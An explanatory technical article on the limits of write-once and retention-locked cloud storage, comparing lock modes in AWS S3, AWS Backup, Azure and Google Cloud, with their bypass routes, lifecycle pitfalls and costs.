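# The limits of write-once and retention-locked storage

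## What a write-once lock promises

Write once, read many (WORM) storage prevents users from altering or deleting data for a set time but still lets them read it. Companies use it for records they must keep by law, and for backups that have to survive ransomware, a careless administrator or an AI agent with an administrator's credentials. Most WORM storage today uses ordinary rewritable disks and software that enforces a retention lock, a rule that stops the storage system from deleting or overwriting an item until a date passes. The large cloud providers all offer retention locks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Object Lock in its S3 storage service, Microsoft has immutability policies for Azure Blob Storage, and Google has Bucket Lock and Object Retention Lock.

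People often call locked data "immutable", which overstates what a lock does. A lock blocks particular requests at a particular point in a storage system. Data can still disappear or become useless through parts of the system the lock does not control. An escape hatch is any way this can happen before the lock's end date, and vendors' own manuals describe several.

### From burnt discs to refused requests

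WORM discs for computers came to market in 1984, according to EBSCO's *Introduction of Optical Discs for Data Storage*. Their guarantee was physical, because a laser made a mark that no later command could remove. Paul Wehrenberg, who worked on write-once media at the Ampex Corporation in the 1970s, describes one early design in *History of the Optical Disc*. The French firm Thomson-CSF, and later Alcatel Thomson Gigadisc, coated glass discs with thin layers, the last of which was soft gold. The laser exploded the material under the gold and raised a microscopic bump, but repeated reading deformed the bumps until the error rate became unacceptable. Mixtures of dye and polymer worked better, and Philips and Sony specified a write-once compact disc, the CD-R, in 1988. Other discs were ablative, meaning that the laser burned away spots in a recording layer. ESJ's *Eat the WORM* (2000) says the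 ablative discs then in use were made with tellurium.

Write-once optical discs lost out because they handled large archives poorly. Hsu, Huang and Ong (2004) explained in *Content Immutable Storage*, a white paper from IBM's research division, that WORM optical storage could not improve much in speed or density, so organisations with growing archives had to manage more and more discs and could not find a given record quickly. Vendors responded with rewritable magnetic disks and software to protect them. American securities regulators had allowed this in May 2003 by accepting any electronic system that prevented rewriting and erasure, and eWeek named EMC's Centera and Network Appliance's SnapLock among the products this made acceptable.

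Hsu and colleagues thought this a bad trade because, they argued, software on rewritable disks gave inadequate protection when the likely attacker was an insider with a great deal to gain. They were promoting their own storage concept, but academic researchers took the same argument further. In their conference tutorial *Towards Regulatory Compliance in Data Management*, Sion and Winslett (2007) called the disk products "soft-WORM". In their example, an owner regrets storing a record and alters both the record and its checksum (a short code computed from the data to reveal changes) before investigators arrive. They concluded that WORM is impossible without active tamper-proof hardware. They sketched a design in which a protected processor signs each record along with a consecutive serial number, so that any gap in the sequence needs a signed proof that the missing record had expired.

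They assumed the owner could open the machine. A cloud customer cannot, which rules out that attack but leaves the provider in physical control. By September 2015, the cloud version had passed its first reviews. AWS's *Amazon Glacier Receives Third-Party Assessment for SEC Rule 17a-4(f) from Cohasset Associates* (2015) announced that a records-management consultancy had found AWS's archive service, with its Vault Lock feature, fit for brokers' records.

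### What the lock attaches to

Cloud object stores hold data as objects, each consisting of content, such as a backup file, along with a name and descriptive metadata. Objects are stored in buckets. Microsoft calls objects "blobs" and buckets "containers". If versioning is on when someone uploads new content under an existing name, the store keeps both the old and new content as separate versions, each with its own identifier.

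AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that S3 Object Lock works only in buckets with versioning enabled, and that a lock protects only the object version named in the request. Google's Bucket Lock instead requires versioning to be off, and the store rejects any attempt to overwrite a protected object.

Each locked version has a retain-until date, after which it can be deleted. The owner can set the date directly, or give the bucket a default duration that S3 adds to each version's creation time. S3 allows retention periods of up to 100 years, and Microsoft allows from one day to 146,000 days (400 years). When nobody knows how long the data must be kept, a legal hold can protect it until an authorised user removes the hold. AWS added event holds in September 2026, as described in *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*. An event hold protects a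 version until someone releases it, and only then does the retention period begin. With a one-year duration, a release on 1 January 2027 produces a retain-until date of 1 January 2028.

The decision whether a version is deletable is a small calculation. Cohasset Associates' *Google Cloud Storage Compliance Assessment* (2023), which Google commissioned, sets it out in enough detail to write down. Let *c* be the object's creation time, *d* the bucket's retention duration and *r* any retain-until date set on the object itself. Google's software permits deletion at time *t* only if

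*t* > max(*c* + *d*, *r*)

and no hold is in force. If someone has released an event hold on the object, the release time takes the place of *c*. The software computes *c* + *d* afresh whenever it needs the answer, so a longer bucket duration also extends the protection of objects already in the bucket. Once the owner has put the settings in locked mode, *d* and *r* can grow but never shrink.

### The path of a delete request

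Suppose someone with an administrator's credentials asks S3 to delete a backup whose lock has a year left. The lock is in compliance mode, the stricter of S3's two modes, so no user of the account can lift it.

S3 first checks the sender's identity. According to AWS's *Making requests*, every request that isn't anonymous carries a signature generated in part from the sender's access keys. A thief who has copied the keys passes this check as easily as the owner does.

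S3 next checks whether the sender has permission to delete the object. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* gives the order in which S3 consults the customer's policies, the written rules about who may do what. S3 first checks that the user's own account has granted the right to delete, then that the bucket's owner has not explicitly denied it, and then evaluates the object owner's policies. An administrator with broad rights passes all of these checks, and S3 skips the first one for the root user, the identity with the highest privileges in the account.

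The lock still prevents deletion of the locked version, but S3's response depends on whether the delete request names that version. If it does, S3 returns a 403 "Access Denied" error. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* confirms that the root user gets the same error. If the request gives only the object's name, S3 returns "200 OK" and adds a delete marker, a placeholder that makes the object look deleted while the locked version remains. A script that checks only the response would then record a successful deletion.

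S3 also returns the 403 code when a user lacks permission, so a failed deletion is weak evidence that a lock exists. Checking the lock settings directly is better. According to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*, a user with the right permissions can look up a version's mode, retain-until date and legal hold status, or list them for a whole bucket.

### Permissions, soft delete and backups

A permission can block a request just as a lock can, but somebody in the organisation can change the permission. If an explicit denial blocks a request, AWS's troubleshooting guidance advises removing the denial from the policy. Even if a bucket policy shuts out every user, an administrator of the wider organisation can open a privileged session and delete the policy. An attacker with the same rights can do the same. The guidance offers no equivalent edit for a version in compliance mode.

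Soft delete lets a deletion appear to succeed but keeps the data recoverable for a limited time. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends it as a default but warns that the data is lost if an attacker soft-deletes every backup and the owner does not notice before the recovery period ends. That period starts when the attacker deletes the data, whereas a fixed retention lock runs from when the owner stores it and is unaffected by deletion requests. On Azure, a blob that was soft-deleted before a lock was applied is still permanently deleted when its soft-delete period ends, unless the owner restores it first.

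A plain backup is a second copy, which helps if a disk fails or someone edits the original by mistake. It offers little protection against an intruder who can delete both copies, which is why ransomware attackers go after backups. A lock protects the version it covers but doesn't create another one. A record therefore needs both a second copy and a lock, and Cohasset Associates assess redundancy as a separate requirement from the non-erasable format for this sort of reason.

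### What the lock rests on

Every request has to pass through the software that enforces the lock. Hsu and colleagues make this a design rule because secure enforcement is worth little if requests can bypass it. They therefore say the enforcing component should be small, isolated from the rest of the system and physically bound to the disks it guards. On a storage machine in a company's own server room, whoever administers the operating system or the disks may be able to bypass the lock. The defence is to deny that access to the people and programs that administer the data.

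A retain-until date also depends on a clock. NetApp's *Unable to delete objects from ONTAP S3 with object locking enabled* (2024) describes a system whose compliance clock, the separate clock that governs its locks, had drifted from the local date. When the backup program Veeam tried to delete old data, it got 403 errors. This was the safer kind of failure, because a slow clock keeps data too long, while a fast one would release it early. A trustworthy lock therefore needs a clock that ordinary administrators cannot set.

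AWS warns in its Object Lock guidance that the lock does not protect against the loss or deletion of encryption keys. S3 encrypts all new objects, and customers can choose to use a customer-managed key, which they can disable or delete. If the key is lost or deleted, the locked version remains intact but nobody can read it. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to protect the key as carefully as the backup, and suggests keeping a paper copy in a safe.

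AWS names one way to delete a compliance-mode object before its retention date, which is to delete the AWS account that holds it. Google's protection similarly depends on the project, its unit for grouping resources. Nobody can delete a bucket that contains locked objects while the project exists. Cohasset Associates advises customers to place a lien on the project, a setting that blocks its deletion until someone removes the lien.

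The provider's promise has commercial limits as well. If a customer with an active retention policy stops paying, Microsoft applies the ordinary data-retention terms of the contract. The hardware can also burn, fail or be removed from the building. IBM acknowledged in its description of an early product, which Sion and Winslett reproduce, that the software would prevent early deletion short of physical destruction of the storage, deliberate corruption of the data or deletion of the product's own database. The usual safeguard is to keep copies in other places under separate control.

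### Three properties inside one word

"Immutable" can mean that nobody can alter the data, that nobody can delete it, or that its owner can still read it and restore from it. A storage system may provide some of these guarantees without the others. On Azure, for example, users can delete a blob once its retention period ends, but they still cannot overwrite it.

Readability is the property people most easily take for granted, but it was already a concern in the days of optical discs. *Optical Disks*, a National Academies Press chapter from the mid-1980s on preserving historical records, lists non-erasable data among the format's advantages. It also estimates that the discs and the machines that read them have a useful life of 10 to 20 years, and concludes that archives must recopy their data at least every 20 years. An archivist could own an unaltered disc and have no drive to read it. Deleting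 a cloud backup's encryption key also leaves the data unaltered but unreadable, and it happens faster.

Restoring from a backup takes more than being able to read it. A lock preserves whatever the owner put under it, including a backup that was already corrupt, so no lock setting can substitute for testing a restore. The NCSC describes an attacker who floods a backup store with corrupted copies and never needs to delete anything. If the system keeps a fixed number of backups, the corrupted copies push out the good ones. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead, retaining a history of versions, and regularly testing that a restore works.

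### Four questions for every escape hatch

Some ways around a write-once lock matter far more than others. An error that someone can cause in a second with one stolen password is a different problem from one that requires a signed request, a month's wait and a phone call. How much a route matters depends on who can use it, how soon it takes effect, who is notified, and whether anyone can reverse it.

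The NCSC suggests that a backup service delay any deletion for an agreed period, but adds that the delay works only if the service also sends an alert through a channel that still functions when an attacker controls the customer's systems. A 30-day delay does not help an owner who learns of the request on day 31. Its strictest suggestion on who may delete data is to refuse destructive requests from every customer account, including machine identities, and to authorise exceptions through a separate channel agreed in advance, so that an intruder would have to compromise two systems.

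A legal hold on S3 shows how the questions work. Any user with permission to place and remove holds can lift one, and its protection ends at once. AWS's logging and monitoring services can alert the owner, but only if someone has set that up beforehand. The owner can put the hold back only if nobody has deleted the version in the meantime. A legal hold alone is therefore poor protection for a backup against a compromised administrator. Adding a retention period in compliance mode to the same version solves this problem, because the retain-until date stays in force even if someone removes the hold.

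## Governance mode, compliance mode and who can lift a lock

On Amazon S3, users with a special permission can remove a retention lock early if it is in governance mode, but nobody can if it is in compliance mode. AWS Backup, Azure and Google Cloud offer much the same choice under other names, but they differ on when a lock becomes permanent.

### Lifting a governance lock

Under governance mode, S3 blocks any attempt to delete a locked object version, shorten its retention period or remove its lock, unless the user has the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission and explicitly asks to bypass the lock. The user does this by including the `x-amz-bypass-governance-retention` header, a field sent with the request. AWS says a user who meets both conditions can work on the version as if it were unprotected. They can delete it with a single request and no waiting period.

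The permission controls who can bypass the lock, while the header only guards against accidents. If someone writes a cleanup script and forgets about the lock, the script won't send the header, so its deletions will fail even if it runs with the bypass permission. Anyone with the permission who means to delete the data can add the header.

The S3 console, the website for managing storage by hand, doesn't offer even this protection against accidents, because it sends the header by default. AWS warns that a deletion made there will succeed if the user has the permission, so an administrator with that permission who selects the wrong backup can delete it despite the lock.

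The defence is to withhold the bypass permission from the identities that people and programs use every day. But a policy that grants every S3 action also grants this permission, and an administrator who can edit policies can restore it. Companies with several AWS accounts can set a resource control policy, which limits what anyone may do to resources such as buckets across those accounts. According to AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events*, neither a bucket policy nor an account's administrator can override such a policy, so it can deny the bypass to everyone in the account. AWS still rates this below compliance mode, because someone with authority above the account can amend the policy.

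### What compliance mode refuses

S3's compliance mode has no bypass permission. No user, including root, can delete a locked object version, change its mode or shorten its retention period. Any user with the ordinary permission to set retention can extend the period. The only way AWS documents to delete the version early is to delete the whole account.

AWS's own staff apparently can't delete objects locked in compliance mode either. A customer asked whether they could in *Are objects under compliance mode with retention period deletable?*, a thread on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. An AWS support engineer replied that they could not and that the retention period had to end first. The engineer's reason was that privacy and security policies keep AWS staff away from customers' data. This describes company policy and doesn't establish whether the software would technically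 allow deletion.

Each object version has its own mode. S3 applies a bucket's default mode and retention period only when an upload doesn't specify its own. A bucket with a compliance-mode default may therefore contain versions uploaded in governance mode or with a much shorter retention period. AWS warns that a default is not an enforcement control and recommends a policy that rejects uploads with the wrong settings. The owner has to check the lock on a particular backup's object version to find out who can delete it.

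### Legal holds

Placing or removing a legal hold requires a separate permission, `s3:PutObjectLegalHold`. If a version has both a governance lock and a legal hold, AWS says the hold continues to block deletion and overwriting after the lock is bypassed. A user with only the bypass permission therefore cannot delete or overwrite that version.

Anyone with the legal hold permission can remove the hold, so combining the two locks helps only if the owner gives the two permissions to different people. An intruder would then have to compromise both people. If one administrator has both permissions, deleting the backup takes only one more request than it would without the hold.

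### Vault Lock and its grace time

AWS Backup, a separate service, stores backups of disks, databases, file systems and S3 buckets in vaults. Its Vault Lock feature applies to a whole vault. AWS says that while the lock is on, the service denies any attempt to delete a backup or change how long the vault keeps it, even by the root user.

In governance mode, users with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, they can change or remove it only during a grace time, which the owner sets to at least 72 hours. After that, neither users nor AWS can change or remove the lock.

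During the grace time, the owner can correct a mistake, but an intruder with enough privileges can also remove the compliance-mode lock. This period can last far longer than three days, because AWS accepts any value up to 36,500 days, or about a century. The vault shows `"Locked": true` both during and after it, so the owner needs to check `LockDate` to see when the grace time ends.

A lock command creates a compliance-mode lock if it includes a grace time and a governance-mode lock if it doesn't. An administrator who leaves out the grace time by mistake gets a weaker lock than intended.

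### Locked and unlocked policies on Azure

Azure's retention policies for containers start out unlocked. An unlocked policy stops users from deleting or overwriting blobs, but they can still shorten the retention period or delete the policy. Once the policy is locked, they can only extend the period. Microsoft allows five extensions over the lifetime of a locked container policy, so an owner who adds a few months at a time will soon run out. Policies on individual blob versions have no such limit.

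An unlocked policy resembles governance mode, but Microsoft intends it only for short tests and recommends locking it, typically within 24 hours. Someone may forget to lock it. Microsoft notes that if a user uploads a blob with its own policy instead of the container's default, that policy stays unlocked until someone explicitly locks it. Microsoft also warns that unlocked policies don't prevent someone from deleting the entire storage account, the Azure resource that holds the containers, whereas a single container with a locked policy makes that deletion fail.

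The owner may not find out that someone has weakened an unlocked policy. Azure keeps an audit log for each container's policy that shows who ran each command and when, but logging typically starts only when someone locks the policy. The log doesn't cover changes to policies on individual versions. The broader Azure Activity log covers management operations, but customers must arrange to store it for as long as they need it.

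### Two kinds of lock on Google Cloud

Google's Bucket Lock applies one retention policy to everything in a bucket, including objects that were there before the policy. Google Cloud's *Use and lock retention policies* explains that a user who is allowed to update the bucket can change or remove the policy while it is unlocked. Locking the policy is irreversible, and any later attempt to shorten or remove it fails with an error. Google Cloud says the only way to remove a locked policy is to delete the bucket once every object in it has reached the end of its retention period.

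Object Retention Lock works on individual objects. Its two modes are called Unlocked and Locked, although Google Cloud labels them GOVERNANCE and COMPLIANCE in one of its APIs. A user needs a special permission to shorten or remove an unlocked retention setting, and on the command line must also add an override flag, much like S3's header. Google Cloud's *Enable and use object retention configurations* lists this permission as part of the Storage Admin role, so anyone with that role can lift an unlocked setting.

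Locking an existing setting requires the same permission, so Google restricts who can make a setting permanent as well as who can remove one. This is sensible because a permanent lock can be an expensive mistake. Google applies the later of the bucket's date and the object's own, so a locked bucket policy still protects an object after someone removes its individual setting.

The table summarises who can lift each lock before its retain-until date.

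| Lock | Who can lift it early | When |
|---|---|---|
| S3, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission | At any time |
| S3, compliance mode | Nobody, including the root user | Never, while the account exists |
| S3, legal hold | Users with the legal hold permission | At any time |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Users with sufficient permissions | At any time |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Users with sufficient permissions | Only during the grace time |
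| Azure, unlocked policy | Users who can manage the policy | Until someone locks it |
| Azure, locked policy | Nobody | Never, while the policy's period runs |
| Google bucket policy, unlocked | Users who can update the bucket | Until someone locks it |
| Google bucket policy, locked | Nobody | Never, while the period runs |
| Google object retention, Unlocked mode | Users with the override permission | Until someone locks it |
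| Google object retention, Locked mode | Nobody | Never, while the period runs |

### How an event hold sets the date

All these locks are awkward to use when nobody knows how long the data must stay. A company may have to keep a contract for five years after it ends, but the contract might be renewed or end early. Before AWS added event holds, customers could set a retention date far in the future. In compliance mode, that meant paying for storage they no longer needed, and in governance mode, it left the data open to a bypass. They could also extend the date on a schedule, often every 30 days, with a separate request for each object. Or they could use a legal hold, but removing it doesn't start a retention period.

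An event hold has a mode, either governance or compliance, and a duration of between one day and 100 years. While the hold is on, S3 calculates the retain-until date as if the hold were being released now, by adding the duration to the current time, so the date moves forward every day. With a one-year duration, an owner who checks on 1 February 2027 sees 1 February 2028, and an owner who checks on 1 March 2027 sees 1 March 2028.

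The date never moves backwards. Let *t* be the current time, *D* the duration and *R* the latest retain-until date so far, including any minimum date the owner has set. While the hold is on, the retain-until date is

max(*R*, *t* + *D*)

and releasing the hold fixes the date at the value this formula gives at that moment. AWS gives an example with a minimum date of 1 January 2029 and a one-year duration. If someone releases the hold on 1 June 2028, the version stays locked until 1 June 2029. If someone releases it on 1 January 2027, adding a year gives only 1 January 2028, so the minimum date applies instead.

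Users can reduce the duration while the hold is on, but this doesn't make the version deletable any sooner than the date S3 already shows. Suppose a two-year duration has produced a date of 1 January 2029, and someone cuts the duration to one year. The formula's second term drops to 1 January 2028, but S3 keeps the later date. The date stays at 1 January 2029 for a year, until the current time plus one year reaches it, and then moves forward again.

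Releasing the hold starts a countdown, which gives an owner time to notice a malicious release and extend the date or set a new hold. A company can also split deletion between two people, giving one identity permission to release holds and another permission to delete versions, with the waiting period in between. AWS points out that a legal hold allows the same split, but the second person can delete the data as soon as the first removes the hold.

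This arrangement depends on compliance mode. In governance mode, a single user with the bypass permission can release the hold, shorten the date and delete the version. Google's event-based holds start a similar countdown, and there too the owner has to lock the bucket's retention policy to stop others from shortening it.

### The case for an override

A lock that nobody can lift also preserves mistakes. Someone may type the wrong number of years, choose the wrong bucket or lock test data that nobody needs. A customer asked on AWS re:Post about an extreme case, a bucket in compliance mode with a default retention period of 100 years, and the support engineer offered no way to undo it.

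In AWS Backup, this problem can have no end date. Users can set a backup's retention to "Always", so the service never deletes it automatically. Normally they can still delete it themselves, but AWS warns that in a compliance-mode vault, nobody can ever delete or alter these backups once the grace time is over. The customer keeps paying for them for as long as the account exists.

An intruder can also use a lock to do harm. Keinan (2025), in *The risks of S3 Object Lock*, an article for the cloud company DoiT, describes how an attacker could break into an account and store huge files, or even illegal material, under a long compliance-mode lock. The owner would then face a bill of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a month for data that nobody can remove. Closing the account would end the charges, but the owner would first have to move everything else out of it, which Keinan says can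 take weeks or months. Keinan doesn't cite a case of this attack happening, but recommends a resource control policy that blocks Object Lock in accounts that don't need it, with an exception for a few trusted users such as the security team.

An override would solve all of these problems, but it would also let anyone who stole the right credentials delete the backups, which is the attack compliance mode is meant to prevent. Whether an override is worth having depends partly on how much a mistaken lock costs.

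### The price of 100 terabytes for ten years

Suppose someone mistakenly locks 100 TB for ten years in S3 Standard, the default storage class. *S3 cost calculator* (Priyanka, 2026), a guide from the cost-management company Usage.ai, gives the September 2026 list price in AWS's Northern Virginia region as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 TB. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists the next 450 TB at $0.022. An AWS billing example quoted on AWS re:Post uses the same two rates.

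The pricing page, AWS's *Amazon S3*, counts a terabyte as 1,024 gigabytes, so each half of the data comes to 51,200 GB. The monthly charge is

51,200 × $0.023 + 51,200 × $0.022 = $2,304

and over 120 months the owner pays $276,480, if prices stay the same. Locking the data for the full 100 years would cost about $2.8 million.

The owner can reduce this bill without lifting the lock by moving the data to one of S3's cheaper storage classes, which are meant for rarely read data. AWS says a lock stays in force when an object moves between classes. The cheapest class, Glacier Deep Archive, costs $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, according to Priyanka. At that rate, 100 TB costs about $101 a month, or $12,165 over ten years, which is less than a twentieth of the original bill.

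The move costs $0.05 per 1,000 objects, so the saving depends on the size of the files. If the 100 TB is made up of 100 MB files, there are about a million of them and the move costs around $52. If it is made up of 50 KB log files, there are more than two billion, and the move costs about $107,000. AWS also charges for 40 KB of metadata for each archived object, which nearly doubles the billed storage for 50 KB files.

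Backups in AWS Backup cost more. In its Northern Virginia example, AWS charges $0.05 per gigabyte per month for backups of S3 data and counts 1 TB as 1,000 GB. On that basis, 100 TB costs $5,000 a month, or $600,000 over ten years. If someone had set those backups to "Always" in a permanently locked vault, the charge would be $60,000 a year indefinitely. AWS has since introduced a cheaper tier for S3 backups, which it says saves about 30%. Ten years of storage would then cost a little over $420,000, because the data must first spend 60 days at the normal rate.

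These are large sums for a typing error, but shorter retention periods cost less. Locking the same 100 TB in S3 Standard for 30 days by mistake would cost about $2,300. The argument for an override is therefore much stronger for records that must be kept for years than for backups that are replaced every month. For the backups, it is worth risking a few thousand dollars of wasted storage to have a lock that a thief with an administrator's password cannot lift.

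### Catching the mistake first

Most alternatives to an override try to catch the error before the lock becomes permanent. During Vault Lock's 72-hour grace time, an owner can look for backups set to "Always" and check that ordinary backup jobs still work. The grace time only helps if somebody makes these checks, and a longer one leaves the vault open to an intruder for longer. S3's compliance mode has no grace time, so a lock on an object version takes effect immediately.

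For S3, AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode first. Microsoft's unlocked policies serve the same purpose, and Google's unlocked settings can too. Testing can show that a retention period is too long, or that a program fails because it needs to overwrite its own files. For example, Microsoft says some database backup tools create a blob and then add to it, which an active retention policy can block. Even after testing, someone can still make a new mistake when re-entering the settings for the permanent lock.

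Policies can also limit how long a lock may last. On S3, a bucket policy can reject requests to set a retention period above a maximum, which is 10 days in AWS's example. Vault Lock has its own maximum, and backup jobs with a longer retention period fail. This limit doesn't affect backups already in the vault, so an old backup set to "Always" would remain. On Google Cloud, an organisation can require new or updated bucket policies to use particular retention periods, which would stop an administrator from choosing 100 years by accident.

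The S3 limits have gaps. S3 checks the maximum retention period when someone makes a request, but the retention date under an event hold keeps moving afterwards and can pass the maximum. AWS therefore advises owners who want a firm limit to also restrict who can set event holds. Bucket defaults are harder to control. Dell's *ECS*, a support article about Dell's own S3-compatible storage, describes customers who wrote a policy to allow only governance mode and found that users could still make compliance mode a bucket's default. The policy system cannot read the mode in such a request because it is in the message body. It is safer to deny everyone except a few administrators permission to change bucket defaults.

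Event holds can also limit how long a mistaken lock lasts. An owner can put a backup under an event hold in compliance mode with a duration of 30 days and no minimum date. The backup stays locked while the hold is on, even if that is ten years. If the owner discovers after a week that the lock was a mistake, they can release the hold and delete the data 30 days later. But an intruder who can release the hold also has to wait only 30 days, so the owner must notice the release and respond within that time.

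## New versions, lifecycle rules and the end of the retention period

Even a compliance-mode lock protects only the version it is applied to, and only until the retention period ends. Users can still add to the bucket while the lock is in force. An owner can therefore lose backups, or wrongly believe they are lost, while every lock works as documented.

### Hidden under a delete marker

When someone deletes a locked backup by name, S3 reports success and places a delete marker on top of it. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, a later request for the backup by name returns a 404 "Not Found" error, and an ordinary listing of the bucket omits the backup. The locked version appears only in a listing of all versions, available in the S3 console under "Show versions". This looks so much like a broken lock that Dell has a support article explaining that its storage follows AWS's design.

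A new upload under an existing name hides the old version in the same way. If ransomware uploads an encrypted copy of a backup, the good version remains locked in storage. But a restore program that specifies only the name will fetch the encrypted copy, so the operator has to choose a version from before the attack.

The operator can recover a hidden backup by downloading the older version or by deleting the delete marker, which makes the version beneath it current again. Delete markers have no WORM protection, so the second method works even while the backup is locked. AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains that the request must include the marker's own version identifier, because a delete request with only the object's name adds another marker.

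During an attack, downloading an earlier version of a deleted object is safer than removing its delete marker. According to AWS's *How can I retrieve an Amazon S3 object that was deleted*, downloading requires permission to read object versions, whereas removing the marker requires permission to delete them. A person or program with the delete permission could also destroy any version whose lock has ended.

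Google Cloud now allows Bucket Lock and versioning on the same bucket, so the effect of a delete request depends on whether versioning is on. Without versioning, Google Cloud returns a 403 error for any attempt to delete or replace a retained object. With versioning, the request makes the live version noncurrent but doesn't remove it. Google Cloud's *Options for controlling data lifecycles* explains that the owner can restore it as the live version.

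On Azure, the effect of deleting or overwriting a blob depends on whether the policy applies to a whole container or to individual versions. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says that a container policy blocks both actions, though users can still add new blobs. Policies on individual versions work more like S3. Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says that deleting the current version turns it into a previous version, which keeps its retention policy. Overwriting a blob also keeps the old content as a previous version.

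If the storage system refuses deletions and overwrites outright, an attempted deletion produces an error that somebody can notice. But this would break a database export that writes to the same name every night, which versioning allows.

Some changes to a protected item are still possible. An Azure setting lets programs add data to the end of a locked log without changing what is already there. The retention period then runs from the last addition, so a log with a 90-day policy that receives entries for 10 days stays locked for 100 days in total. Google lets users edit parts of a retained object's metadata, so an owner shouldn't keep anything there that a restore depends on.

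### Lifecycle rules after the lock ends

A lifecycle rule is a standing instruction to move or delete stored data once it reaches a given age. Most owners of locked backups need one, because the end of a lock allows a version to be deleted but doesn't delete it.

AWS's *Expiring objects* describes two kinds of deletion rule for versioned buckets. An expiration rule acts on the current version and adds a delete marker. A noncurrent-version rule permanently deletes older versions a set number of days after they stop being current.

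Neither kind can delete a locked version, but both keep running while the lock is on. Let *R* be the version's retain-until date, *n* the time it became noncurrent and *N* the rule's waiting period. The rule can delete the version from

max(*R*, *n* + *N*)

Suppose the owner stores a backup on 1 March with a 30-day lock, someone deletes it by name on 10 March, and a rule removes noncurrent versions after seven days. The seven days end on 17 March, but the lock lasts until 31 March, so S3 deletes the backup shortly after the lock ends. The exact time is hard to predict because, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon S3 Lifecycle issues*, S3 rounds the date to midnight UTC the next day and may take longer to carry out the deletion.

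Anyone who can change the bucket's lifecycle rules can arrange for backups to be deleted as their locks end. A new rule also applies to objects already in the bucket. A bucket policy doesn't stop these deletions, even if it denies every action to every user, because S3 carries them out internally and doesn't check them against the policy. To stop them, the owner has to edit, disable or delete the rule, and the change can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

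The deletions are also easy to miss. AWS's CloudTrail logs external requests to S3, but AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* says CloudTrail's object-level logs don't include lifecycle actions. S3's server access logs do include them, although AWS doesn't guarantee that those logs are complete. Owners can also set S3 to notify them when a rule deletes something. An alert when someone changes the rules is more useful, because it can arrive while the backups are still locked.

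The main defence is to withhold permission to change lifecycle rules from the accounts that people and programs use every day. AWS suggests that owners can go further by giving nobody permission to delete versions and leaving all permanent deletion to a lifecycle rule. This removes the need for a cleanup program with credentials that can delete versions, but it makes controlling who can change the rule much more important.

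Google's lifecycle rules also don't delete an object until its retention period ends, even if the object has already met the rule's conditions. It is less clear what Azure's rules do once the period ends. Microsoft says a rule's delete action won't work on any blob in an immutable container, and makes no exception for blobs whose retention period has ended, although users can delete those by hand. An owner who expects a rule to clear out old backups should test it first, because backups that aren't deleted may keep adding to the storage bill.

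When Azure's rules delete blobs, the blobs go into soft delete if it is on, so the owner can still recover them, according to Microsoft's *Lifecycle management policies that delete blobs*. Stopping a bad rule takes longer than on S3 because changes can take up to 24 hours to take effect, and deleting the policy doesn't stop a run already in progress. Microsoft recommends disabling the policy, waiting 24 hours and then deleting it.

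### Backups that never had a lock

Turning on Object Lock for an S3 bucket makes locks possible but doesn't lock any objects, according to AWS's *Applying Amazon S3 Object Lock at scale for petabytes of existing data*. If the owner then sets a default retention period, S3 applies it to new uploads but not to objects already in the bucket. A company that sets a 30-day default today could therefore have years of older backups that any administrator can delete.

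The default retention period can also change. AWS's *Configuring S3 Object Lock* says nobody can turn Object Lock off once it is on, but it also gives the command for removing the default. Existing locks then stay in force, but new backups have no lock unless the backup program sets one. The uploads still succeed, so the backup program has no error to report. The defence is again a policy that rejects any upload without the required lock.

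Azure's version-level policies have a similar gap. Even if a container's default policy is locked, a user can upload a blob with no policy. A later change to the default doesn't affect blobs already there. A container-level policy avoids both problems because it covers every blob, and individual blobs can't have their own policies. The retention period runs from each blob's creation, so if the owner sets a five-year policy, a one-year-old blob stays locked for four more years.

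Google's bucket policy is also retroactive. In Google's example, an owner adds a one-year policy to a bucket that holds a month-old object and a two-year-old object. The first stays protected for another 11 months, but users can delete the second immediately because it is already more than a year old. A retroactive policy therefore doesn't protect backups older than its retention period, which may include the only copies from before a slow attack began.

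Because Google's protection depends on a single policy, removing that policy while it is unlocked removes its protection from every object in the bucket at once, whereas removing S3's default affects only future uploads.

AWS recommends locking existing S3 data by listing the objects and using S3 Batch Operations, which applies the same change to many objects. The quickest way to make the list includes only the latest version of each object, so older versions stay unlocked unless the owner uses an inventory report that lists them by version identifier. The owner can also use these reports to find versions that have no lock.

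### Fourteen days after the backups stop

Suppose a company makes one backup a day and locks each for a fixed 14 days in compliance mode. On day 0, just after that day's backup, an intruder stops the backup program and tries to delete every copy. The deletions fail at first, but a lifecycle rule or a repeated request removes each copy as its lock ends.

There are 14 locked copies on day 0, aged from 0 to 13 days. One lock ends each day, starting with the oldest, so after *x* days

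14 − *x*

copies are still locked. An owner who notices after a week has seven copies left, and one who notices after two weeks may have none. A 14-day lock gives the owner 14 days only for the newest copy.

That copy may not be usable. If the intruder began corrupting the data *k* days before day 0, the newest clean copy is *k* days old on day 0, and only 14 − *k* − *x* clean copies are still locked on day *x*. With *k* = 5, the last clean copy loses its lock on day 9, while five corrupted copies are still locked.

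Now suppose the company uses a 14-day event hold instead, and normally releases each hold when the backup is 14 days old. If the intruder releases all the remaining holds on day 0, those copies stay locked until day 14. The company has two weeks to find the problem and still has all 14 copies to choose from.

This protection requires more storage because each backup now stays locked for 28 days, 14 under the hold and 14 after its release. The company therefore normally has 28 locked copies instead of 14. A fairer comparison is with a 28-day fixed lock, which requires the same amount of storage.

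| Days after the attack | Locked copies, 14-day fixed lock | Locked copies, 14-day event hold | Locked copies, 28-day fixed lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| 13 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

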